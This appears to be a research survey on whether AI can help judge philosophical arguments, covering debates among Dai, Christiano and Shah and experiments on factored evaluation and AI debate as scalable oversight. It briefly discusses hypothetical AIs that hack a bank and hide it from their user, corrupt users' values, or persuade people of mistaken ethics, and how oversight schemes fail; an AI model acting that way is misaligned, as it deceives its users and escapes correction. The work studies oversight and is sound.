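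This is a good argument that philosophical knowledge doesn't require a theory, but Dai doesn't deny that. He wrote that people developed their philosophical abilities for "some mysterious reason" and that AIs might do the same, and he asked how anyone would know if the AIs had.

The example also concerns a refutation, which is an easier case. A single counterexample can refute a general principle, and people can often recognise one. A tool could therefore earn some trust by finding counterexamples, even if nobody trusted it to choose among the remaining principles. An assistant that only flags errors needs less justification than one that certifies arguments as sound, provided that its users don't treat the absence of a warning as approval.

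Other critics reject the idea that philosophy is special. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards it as one science among many, which differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, AI methods that speed up science have a better chance of helping with philosophy too. Dai replied that mathematics has axiomatic set theory and natural science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting data that gives more weight to simpler explanations. He challenged anyone who calls philosophy a science to produce a comparable formal account of it.

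He admitted that even these accounts are incomplete. The challenge shows that people understand philosophy less well than science, but it doesn't show that they need to understand it better before building these tools. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone wrote down Solomonoff induction, although they could check those discoveries against experiments.

There may also be no right answer about how to reason. One critic suggested that Dai may confuse uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. In that case, no theory could show that a tool's verdicts were correct, and people would have to choose which way of reasoning to endorse. Another commenter thought this would make the work more urgent, since people should make that choice before they delegate it to systems smarter than themselves.

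A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) complained that metaphilosophy is so broad a concept that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. That is a reasonable complaint about metaphilosophy as a research programme, but the argument about tools depends on only one part of the subject, namely which kinds of argument deserve trust.

### Putting the hard questions off

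Christiano gave the main reply to Dai in 2021, arguing that people can put off the hard moral questions until the period of rapid change is over.

Dai had already considered this in 2019, when he listed five ways that AI could turn out well despite the difficulty of philosophy. Three require early progress: people could solve the important philosophical problems themselves, solve metaphilosophy, or build AI that learns philosophical reasoning from humans or simulations of them.

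The other two rely on delay. In one, everyone agrees to stop technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Dai thought it fairly likely that they would need at least a hundred years. In the other, AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they help their users and accept correction from them. Until users who care about philosophy work out the answers, the AI systems protect them and secure them a fair share of the universe's resources.

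Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about corrigible AI and planned to write in his newsletter that it might "just work". Dai objected that users' values might be corrupted in the meantime. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs would tend to do what users want, including things that gradually corrupt those users' values. If the AIs answered to the companies instead, that much power might corrupt the companies. A corrigible AI also has to consult someone when it is unsure, and in a fast-changing world some of its questions could change that person's values for the worse.

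Shah thought a cautious AI could hold back risky questions while it helped its overseers develop a theory of value corruption. They could even work on metaphilosophy together, which should be easier with a corrigible AI than without one. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by then, their AI probably won't be much help. Shah saw no reason to believe this and expected AI to have roughly the same balance of abilities as humans.

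Dai answered that technology has a ground truth. Engineers find out when a design fails, so developers can push machine learning hard without progress going "off the rails". Even if an AI seemed to help with philosophy, he asked, how would people know that it wasn't leading them astray? Shah agreed that it was risky to rely on AI acquiring philosophical ability by the same unknown route as humans. He remained optimistic, but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter.

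Postponement weakens premise 1, because a tool that doesn't have to judge a question can't get it wrong. It works best for questions such as how much insects matter, where people can mostly avoid irreversible decisions until they know more. Another commenter, avturchin, proposed making this a general rule, which would mean giving up enormous opportunities in the meantime.

In 2026, Dai described an otherwise aligned superintelligence at a time when events are moving too fast for people to follow. It can't put off deciding which alliances to join, how to bargain, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself and how to treat other AIs. It can't just ask its user, who may be bad at philosophy, and it may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought. In the meantime, it must also protect the user from manipulation. Dai believes that this requires it to distinguish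 good arguments from merely persuasive ones, while Christiano hoped that avoiding untrusted material would provide much of the protection.

### A well-meaning adviser that is wrong

One writer who favours pausing AI development worries that even an aligned AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could adopt badly mistaken ethical principles and permanently convince people of them. A debate between AIs would expose the mistake only if the opposing AI could find it. An assistant trained to spot manipulative techniques might find none, because the persuasive AI would be giving its honest opinion.

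Ordinary training could produce such an adviser. To make an AI better at philosophy, developers might train it on the grades professional philosophers give its arguments. But like RLHF, this would reward whatever persuades the judges, however expert they are.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a plan that begins in much this way. Philosophers would grade AIs until some AIs surpassed most human philosophers, then those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Graders would assess the quality of the reasoning regardless of whether they agreed with the conclusion, but Deans-Browne and colleagues found that ordinary readers struggle to do this.

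Errors could also build up. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that all of the first ten would do so is only about 35%. In a Forethought podcast discussion, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Recognising quality also isn't always easier than producing it. One commenter pointed out that in chess, confirming that a move is the best is as hard as finding it.

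The writer who raised the danger sketched a way to train against it. Developers would use questions with provable answers, penalise the AI whenever it won a person's approval for a provably wrong answer, and hope that the habit of not persuading people of falsehoods carried over to ethics. The writer thought this probably wouldn't work and might increase the risk, but expected that there must be some way to make AI better at being correct than at being persuasive.

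Dai has made a related argument in recent comments calling for an immediate pause. He says AI training needs large amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy provides neither. AI might therefore slow philosophical progress in absolute terms if it is better at inventing plausible arguments, or at convincing people that their own bad ideas are good, than at finding the truth. He wants people to use a pause partly to work on metaphilosophy, so that the first human-level AIs can be competent and critical advisers.

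He has also qualified his position. He now thinks people are so bad at high-level strategy that, without a pause, an AI's strategic competence might matter more than its philosophical competence. He has noted that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That partly weakens his warning that philosophy will fall behind, but producing arguments faster helps only if someone can tell which ones are good.

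In a June 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions were enough, a society might be able to use tools that nobody could certify, as long as no tool's verdict could bind everyone permanently.

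## Can an argument be judged one step at a time?

Meta-execution can protect people from a bad argument only if they can judge one piece of it without seeing the rest. Debate depends on something similar, because the judge often has to settle a single disputed step. Researchers can test whether people can do this through factored evaluation, which doesn't require advanced AI or a theory of philosophy. They choose a claim whose truth they already know, divide the argument for it among ordinary people so that each sees only one step, and check whether the group reaches the right verdict.

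Ought ran such a test on claims about film reviews, and Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

An expert read a randomly chosen review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim in a claim tree, supporting it with several subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

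The judges never saw the review. Some read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others read a single subclaim and estimated how likely it was to be true given the quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree looked valid.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, averaging 4.2 steps each. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including some on simpler versions of the same trees. In the simplest version, judges saw only the claim, and their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. When they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 claims right. Any success with the full trees therefore had to come from the arguments.

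Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, as would anyone mainly worried about being fooled. At its best, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, for a precision of 0.91. But it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42. It also rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, so 34 of its 49 verdicts were right, an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

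These figures depend on how Ought combined the judges' estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data.

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
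| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best settings let a single sceptical judge reject a step. More natural settings, such as taking the median, did little better than rejecting everything. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They were also credulous, giving most steps an average estimate above 50%, even where the expert thought the claim was false.

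Dividing the argument further didn't clearly help either. Ought also tested trees with no subclaims, in which the judge saw only the main claim and quotations for and against it. With settings tuned separately, the trees without subclaims reached an accuracy of 0.65. With the longer trees, just one more true claim and one fewer false claim were accepted. Some judges of the longer trees also had more text to read, which should have helped them.

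Other features of the design probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. Ought's employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought excluded anyone who reported that this had influenced them. The experiment shows that people can sometimes spot a bad step in isolation, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so reliably. A reader who later looked for follow-up results on LessWrong found none.

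### How long arguments fail the weakest-link rule

Ought hoped that much deeper trees would eventually let people check claims about entire collections of books. The weakest-link rule makes that difficult. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound argument with four steps then passes 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%. One with 100 steps passes 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about once in 38,000 attempts. To accept the longer argument as often as the shorter one, judges could wrongly reject only about 0.4% of sound steps.

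The extra rejections don't make acceptance more trustworthy. Suppose judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and a four-step argument contains one bad step, which they wrongly accept 40% of the time. They accept the whole argument 29% of the time (0.9³ × 0.4), so a sound argument is 2.25 times as likely to be accepted as a flawed one. At 100 steps, judges almost always reject both, but the ratio is still 2.25. If half of the arguments were sound, 69% of the accepted ones would be sound at either length. Splitting an argument more finely is therefore useful only if it makes the individual steps easier to judge.

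As with juries in debate, more judges help if their mistakes are independent. With seven such judges voting on each step, a sound 100-step argument would be accepted 76% of the time. But Ought's judges shared a tendency to believe most claims, so a larger panel would have made the same mistake.

### A missing link between true subclaims

Ought looked closely at nine false claims that the group accepted at the 25th-percentile setting. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. In simplified form, its four subclaims were:

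- the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history;
- the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism;
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception;
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who reads these subclaims together easily concludes that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the politics. That isn't in any of the subclaims, and the reviewer was actually glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and none of them could be used to state that the conclusion didn't follow from the subclaims.

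This failure is partly a sign that the steps were too large. If the tree had required a separate subclaim that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, a judge could have asked for a supporting quotation and found none. But the person making a bad argument has no reason to write that subclaim, so somebody else has to notice that it's missing. Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals, which would bring the method closer to debate.

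Smaller steps would make another kind of failure worse. One argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting a review that called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". From those quotations alone, the claim looks more likely than not. The full review shows that one of them is a college graduate and that the reviewer is calling young adults immature. The evidence against the claim was scattered through about 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

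The same problem affected true claims. One reviewer wrote a paragraph sympathetically describing the indignities that a film's heroine suffers before she snaps, but never said that the film was good. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, though no single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality. Ought counted six true claims that the group had rejected at least partly because the evidence for them was ambiguous or indirect in this way.

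### Knowledge that works only on the whole

Larger trees might divide some of these claims, but Dai's translation example suggests that others can never be divided, because a person's knowledge of French may work only on whole sentences. Christiano accepted that such knowledge would be lost, and proposed an "impoverished overseer" that could answer only very common, simple questions. A group of its copies would relearn the rest from books and human experts.

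Dai answered this proposal in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, arguing that division would also damage the group's ability to understand what someone means and to be helpful while leaving that person in control. People who know a language poorly often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, and a group trained on small pieces would likewise read requests too literally without realising it. Being helpful also draws on a lot of knowledge about what people tend to want and how to balance their competing wishes, which most people couldn't write down.

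Dai thought that relearning these abilities from human experts would only move the problem elsewhere. If the group shows the experts long messages, it may expose them to manipulation and then learn from their corrupted answers. If it shows them only fragments, it loses the knowledge it needs from them. He also couldn't see what such a limited overseer would add over training a model directly on the outside sources.

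In the comments, Christiano distinguished errors of competence from errors of intent. Dai had imagined an AI that was told to make money and secretly hacked a bank because it didn't know its user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, and easy enough to avoid. He considered it more serious if the AI hid the hacking because it expected the user to stop it. That would be a deliberate misdeed, which he thought even a group with limited understanding could reliably avoid.

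This is a reasonable answer for an assistant that carries out requests, because a user who remains in control can correct a misunderstanding. It helps much less with judging arguments. Even a group that means well can misread an argument and approve it, and the user may have no way of noticing.

### Many well-behaved agents in a bad bureaucracy

The group might behave badly even if every copy did its own job well, as the LessWrong comment comparing the scheme to a bureaucracy suggested. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the same complaint at length, in what he called a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions.

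Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked in a company knows how badly people divide intellectual work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. He also cites an earlier Ought experiment, in which people took turns of a few minutes on a hard programming problem and left notes for the next person. According to a participant he spoke to, people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the problem alone.

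His most relevant argument is that honest copies can together produce a dishonest result. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling enough, each copy above it passes it up. A huge tree would generate many such messages, and only the most compelling would reach the top. The tree would then be selecting for convincing arguments, whether or not they were correct, even though no copy intended it.

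Shah answered that members of real bureaucracies have their own goals, while copies of one agent would not. He added that developers could design an elaborate working procedure once and give it to every copy, which would be far too expensive with human staff. Wentworth accepted the second point, but replied to the first that people at the small companies he had worked for shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth was too confident, because economists trace many inefficiencies in real organisations to conflicts of interest.

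Most of this criticism is about solving problems, and judging an argument that somebody else has already divided should be easier. One writer on LessWrong explained the difference with a simple model. Suppose every subquestion a person answers improves their understanding by 5%, because people who understand more ask better questions. After 20 subquestions, their understanding has grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. After 200, it has grown by a factor of about 17,000. Someone with a short time limit never gets that far, however many helpers they have, because they can't ask the later questions until they have understood the earlier answers. A judge doesn't have to find the questions at all. In a proof about eigenvalues, for example, one step might be that

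λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what an eigenvalue is.

Ought's version of factored evaluation also blocked the messages that worried Wentworth, because the verdict depended only on numbers between 0 and 100, which can't convey an argument to the next person. Meta-execution offers less protection because it lets copies reply in words.

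### Language models as step-by-step judges

Recent experiments with language models mostly support judging mathematical arguments one step at a time. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 204 competition problems from two reasoning models. For the 146 problems with a definite answer, 80.1% of the answers were right, but mathematics graduate students judged only 39.7% of the solutions to be sound. The team then compared asking a model for one verdict on a whole solution with asking it about each step separately and rejecting the solution if any step failed.

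With Gemini-2.0-flash as the judge, the stepwise method raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding flawed solutions from 75.89% to 83.39%. The gain was especially clear on long solutions. But a judge can reject too many solutions and still get a high F1 score. About 60% of the solutions with a definite answer were unsound, so a judge that rejected all of them would score 75% on that part of the set. A weakest-link rule makes rejection more likely, which may explain some of the improvement.

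*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) split the judging among five models. One checked the final answer, and the other four each looked for a particular kind of faulty reasoning. Their combined verdicts closely matched those of human markers (F1 of 0.93), and the researchers credited this division of work for making the judges reliable. For formal proof-checking by computer, *StepProof* (2025) reports that translating and checking a proof one step at a time was faster and more stable than handling it all at once, although some steps written in ordinary language could not be translated into a form that a program could prove.

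Splitting an argument into steps can hide an error. Suppose a proof says that x² = 9 and therefore x must be 3, which ignores −3. Someone might divide this into "x is a number whose square is 9" and "3 is a number whose square is 9". Both statements are true, but neither includes the mistaken claim that x must be 3. *FaithSieve* (2026) guards against this by telling the model that divides a proof to leave errors uncorrected and to preserve words such as "only", "all" and "must". It then checks for splits that make an inference look better justified than it was.

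Splitting an argument into separate claims works worst when the fault is an omission. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had language models compare answers with a reference answer and decide whether each was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Checking an answer claim by claim worked at least as well as judging it whole when the wrong answers were common misconceptions, and significantly better for two of the four models. But it was 7 to 15.5 points less accurate on one dataset when the faulty answers were correct but incomplete. One model recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers and another only 12.5%, because every claim they checked was true.

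Accuracy rose to between 87% and 97.5% when the models split the reference answer into points and looked for each one in the answer being tested. This is partly because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's points. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand, using a looser definition of completeness, claim-by-claim checking did slightly better than judging the whole answer.

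The models in both Guo's and Zhang's experiments could also read everything while they judged each part. Those results show that attending to one step at a time can help a judge, but they don't test the protection meta-execution is supposed to provide, because every judge would have seen any manipulative passage. Checking for omissions also required a complete reference answer. Nobody has one for an argument about factory farming, so the judge needs someone else to supply what the argument left out.

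## Does hearing both sides move judges toward the truth?

A judge who checks an argument claim by claim can still miss what it leaves out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the omission. To test whether this helps, researchers choose questions with known answers, have one debater argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and count how often judges choose correctly. Some experiments found that debate helped judges a great deal and others found no effect, partly because they compared debate with different alternatives.

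### What debate has to beat

Suppose judges who hear debates answer 75% of questions correctly. Whether that is good depends on how they would have done without the debates. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The judge can normally question the consultant before choosing between the two answers. Experimenters assign consultants the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, the same as guessing.

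*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because a consultant defending a false answer tries only to sound truthful.

But a real assistant is seldom wrong half the time. If a model can answer 90% of questions correctly and a judge always believes it, the judge scores 90% when the model chooses which answer to argue for, an arrangement called open consultancy. The same judge scores 50% when experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time. A debate that brought this judge to 75% would be a 25-point improvement over assigned answers but would fall 15 points short of open consultancy.

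The 90% is also less useful than it looks, because the judge accepts every mistake the model makes. In training, such a judge would reward all of the model's answers equally, so the model would not learn which were right.

A single adviser can help people when nobody forces it to lie. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

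### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write short arguments for two possible answers. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in another. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy.

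Michael and colleagues tried again with longer debates and more skilled debaters. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, that the judge had not read. They could quote it briefly, with software marking the quotations as genuine, but one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the text. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be correct and could accept a small penalty to hear more.

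Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence that would have helped, while in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters and consultants should make the first kind of error rarer and the second more common. The team added consultancy partway through the study instead of running both conditions side by side throughout, which weakens the comparison.

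When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for debate to matter. The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a large benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
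|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters would mislead judges more. To make debaters more persuasive, they mostly avoided further training and instead had a debater write up to 16 versions of each argument, from which another model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters with the right answer gained more than those with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

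This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it comes from disputes in which the debaters could show the judge a genuine passage of the story. If one debater says that a character died, the other can quote a line in which she is alive. Few disputes about whether an animal's suffering outweighs a person's pleasure can be settled by quoting a passage.

Hiding the story also makes it easier for debate to improve the judge's answers, because the debaters can just tell the judge what is in it. A model judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly after reading the whole story, compared with 76% after hearing a debate instead.

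### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The other six included mathematics, logic and questions about images. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when nothing was hidden from the judges, those who heard a debate did no better, or only slightly better, than those who answered alone. Changing the number of turns or letting the judge reason before deciding made little difference. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. They also suspected that their judge models were poor at judging debates because developers had trained them mainly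 to answer questions directly.

The results were more encouraging when the AI chose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the judge was as easily convinced when the consultant chose a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge sided with wrong choices much less often and with right choices only a little less often. For training, this gap matters more than average accuracy, because the judge has to reward right answers more than wrong ones.

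*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mainly compares debate with open consultancy. In both, one model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of the model, the critic, also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model that could see the problem and the whole solution then judged whether the solution was correct.

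The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Task | Debaters → judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judges who checked, without and with a critic |
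|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt, but remains significant.

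Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones was a better predictor of which pairings benefited from debate than the gap in problem-solving ability. The critic was clearly better at this than the judge alone where debate helped, and about equal where it failed. A large gap in problem-solving ability did not explain the difference, since the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 percentage points more of the problems than its judge and the larger Qwen model solved 8.5 points more than its own, yet only the Qwen judge gained from debate.

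The judges also used the critic differently. In the successful pairings, they treated a criticism as a claim to check. If the critic said a program would fail on a particular input, for example, the judge would work out what the program did with that input. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less often once a critic appeared and tended to summarise what each side had said. Checking fell much more for the gpt-oss judge than for the small Qwen one, which still checked about half the time.

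Where debate helped, judges' acceptance rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject noticeably more of the correct ones. Nearly all of this improvement came from a single criticism, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. On programming problems, a second independent consultant was not as useful to judges as a critic.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both unsuccessful pairings had an unhelpful critic and a judge that checked less often, so it is unclear which problem mattered more. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. The same team added mathematics problems in June and then, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), described the pattern as a minimum level of ability that the judge must reach.

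Hidden stories and strong critics both help by giving the judge something it lacked, but the judge must be able to use it. A person who hears that most colds clear up within a week can look that up. Someone who cannot follow a subtle objection to a statistical method can only decide whom to trust, even if the objection is correct. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that debate did best among four methods of oversight at a fixed gap in ability, but that all four did worse as the system under supervision grew stronger.

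### Judges who begin with an opinion

Few judges in the story experiments started with any reason to prefer one answer. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave the first answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People usually know, or believe they know, more about a public controversy than these judges knew about their questions at the start.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Judges gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser (a consultancy) or two (a debate), and answered again. The advisers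 could cite sources. The human study produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

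Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an overall advantage of 10 points over consultancy, 15.2 for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures compare only final scores. Because the groups being compared did not start level, comparing their improvements is fairer, and this reduces debate's advantage to about 8 points overall and only 2 among sceptics. Even the 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. Still, debate improved the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Its advantage differed between them mostly because consultancy affected them differently, which the study doesn't really explain.

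One-sided advice changed many judges' answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. When judges began with the wrong answer and a single AI consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% ended up right. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% stayed right. Even without an opponent, the consultant was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

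Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of debate sessions. In debate, roughly 13% of the judges who began right ended up wrong, and 43% of those who began wrong ended up right.

At these rates, the benefit of debate depends on how many judges start out wrong. If the rates held for a group that started 90% right, debate would correct 4 people in every hundred and mislead 12, lowering accuracy to about 82%. Debate would break even in a group that started about 76% right. People who are right about an easy question may be harder to mislead, so the true break-even point could be higher. But an assistant that set up a debate over every claim its user read would probably do harm on the many questions the user already understood.

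### What 507 people learned from debates

Carro and colleagues studied prior beliefs on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, the 3D printing of organs and images of black holes. They chose participants so that about half held a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before losing interest. The second answer is false, but people who think such aircraft never existed would find it easier to accept.

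Across five conditions, 507 people each chose one of two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultants.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, chance would produce a change this large less than 3% of the time (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

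This supports Rahman and colleagues' finding, but the 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so simply guessing again would have raised its score by about 9 points on average, more than half of the gain. Judging from the percentages, the group had roughly 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may be no better than guessing. With groups of this size, the 9-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

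The judges also had a lot of room to improve, because half of them were selected for holding a false belief. That is a sensible way to test whether debate can correct errors, but it doesn't show how debate would affect typical readers, who might start with more correct beliefs to lose.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the p-value was 1.0 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, so this is no evidence of an improvement. They point out that the two debate groups had nearly identical final scores, but the true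 difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. Debate may well change people's broader picture of a subject, but this experiment was too small to show it.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges. Low confidence could therefore be a reason to look further, though about a quarter of the confident judges were still wrong.

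### Juries of people and juries of models

Combining several human judges helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's separate answers by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures come from a reanalysis of judgments people had made in other conditions, so they are not independent confirmation. Voting also magnifies the majority opinion, so it can help only after a debate that leaves most members right, and would otherwise hurt accuracy.

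Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Members were 63.0% accurate after reading the debate and 62.2% accurate after discussing it for up to ten minutes. In another condition, people deliberated with two language models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Model judges gained much less from debate than people did. Most were already fairly accurate without it, as one would expect from systems trained on a lot of scientific text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 91%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

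The losses may have the same cause as those the COVID-19 figures predict for well-informed people, since a judge who is usually right has more correct answers to lose. Gemma's collapse probably has more to do with its limited ability as a judge, because a debater as strong as Claude Opus 4.5 can make a false statement sound plausible and a very weak judge cannot check it.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate tended to strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief. Copies with the true belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while copies with the false one fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. This resembles the way people rate arguments by their conclusions. It may also be an artefact of the instructions, which told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough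 reasons. Other models responded differently to these conflicting instructions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

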